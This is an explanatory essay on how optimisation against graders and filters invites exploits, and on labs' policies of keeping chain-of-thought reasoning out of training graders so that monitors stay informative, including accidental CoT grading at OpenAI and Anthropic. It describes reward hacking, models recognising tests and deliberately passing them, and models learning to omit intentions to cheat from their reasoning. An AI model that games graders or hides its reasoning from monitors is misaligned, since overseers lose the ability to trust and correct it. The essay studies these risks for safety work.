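For example, someone might want a 600-token essay praising a company. They could ask a language model to write one, which amounts to sampling from essays of that kind and will mostly give reasonable results. Or they could search all possible texts of that length for the one with the highest score for praise, which might be the word "good" repeated 600 times.

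Quantilisation, an intermediate method, chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the generator's ordinary outputs. If it chooses from the top 1%, no kind of output can become more than 100 times as common as before. Best-of-n has a similar limit, and neither limit helps much when exploits are already common. Using a smaller percentage in quantilisation raises scores but reduces safety, so a designer can choose a compromise but can't remove the problem.

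A filter loses this advantage if the generator knows about the filter and wants to pass it. Withholding verdicts from training doesn't rule this out, because an agent that expects its developers to discard it for failing a test may still have a reason to pass. The 50% in the first example assumes that misaligned models pass only 10% of the time, but a model that recognised the test and wanted to pass could do much better.

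A model trained on a grader's verdicts doesn't necessarily seek the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, the models that Egashira and colleagues trained to write "Certainly" may simply have acquired a habit that the checker rewarded. Such a habit can do as much harm as a deliberate exploit, but it wouldn't lead a model to look for new faults once the checker was repaired.

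Exploits found in training therefore don't show whether a model has the aim described in the argument. Højmark and colleagues try to measure that aim directly by giving models contrasting beliefs. A reliable measure would help a developer decide how far to trust a filter.

### What laboratories let graders see

During training, developers of large language models can grade some parts of a model's output and keep the rest for monitoring. The part they most often leave ungraded is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts.

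In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues for the strictest version of this policy: developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, even when a penalty would improve the model. In thezvi's view, training on a monitor's verdicts soon deprives developers of the information they need most.

OpenAI adopted a similar division in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026. They call for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought and should be adjusted to penalise models that try to exploit or hack the training environment. An exploit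 visible in the model's actions can therefore lower its reward, while the model's reasoning does not directly affect the reward and remains available to monitors. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not the deployment of finished models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a reason not to let graders score a model's chain of thought during training. Scoring it could reward the model for leaving out an intention to cheat, which would make the model harder to monitor.

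A grader that can't see the reasoning may reward a result that the reasoning would have shown to be an exploit, so the critic who wanted graders to see everything had a good point about accuracy. But a grader that uses the reasoning also influences what the model writes there. OpenAI accepts a less informed grader to keep a better monitor, though that monitor can still miss accidental exploits like EleutherAI's early examples.

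When the monitor finds something, the developers can act on it without using its verdict as a reward for the model. The Indian Express lists recommendations to clean up the training data and to set up live monitoring that can alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. OpenAI reports that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These responses resemble discarding more than penalising, although repeated changes to the training data can still cause leakage.

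A policy of hiding the reasoning works only if the software enforces it. OpenAI already had a policy against grading chains of thought, but it later discovered that some training runs for its released models had accidentally graded them. It examined whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis.

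Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought from Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding it. Developers can reduce this risk by removing the reasoning before any text reaches a grader and by checking the grader's actual inputs throughout the run.

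Outsiders may soon be able to examine some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will have access to selected models, training data and records of interventions in training, and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
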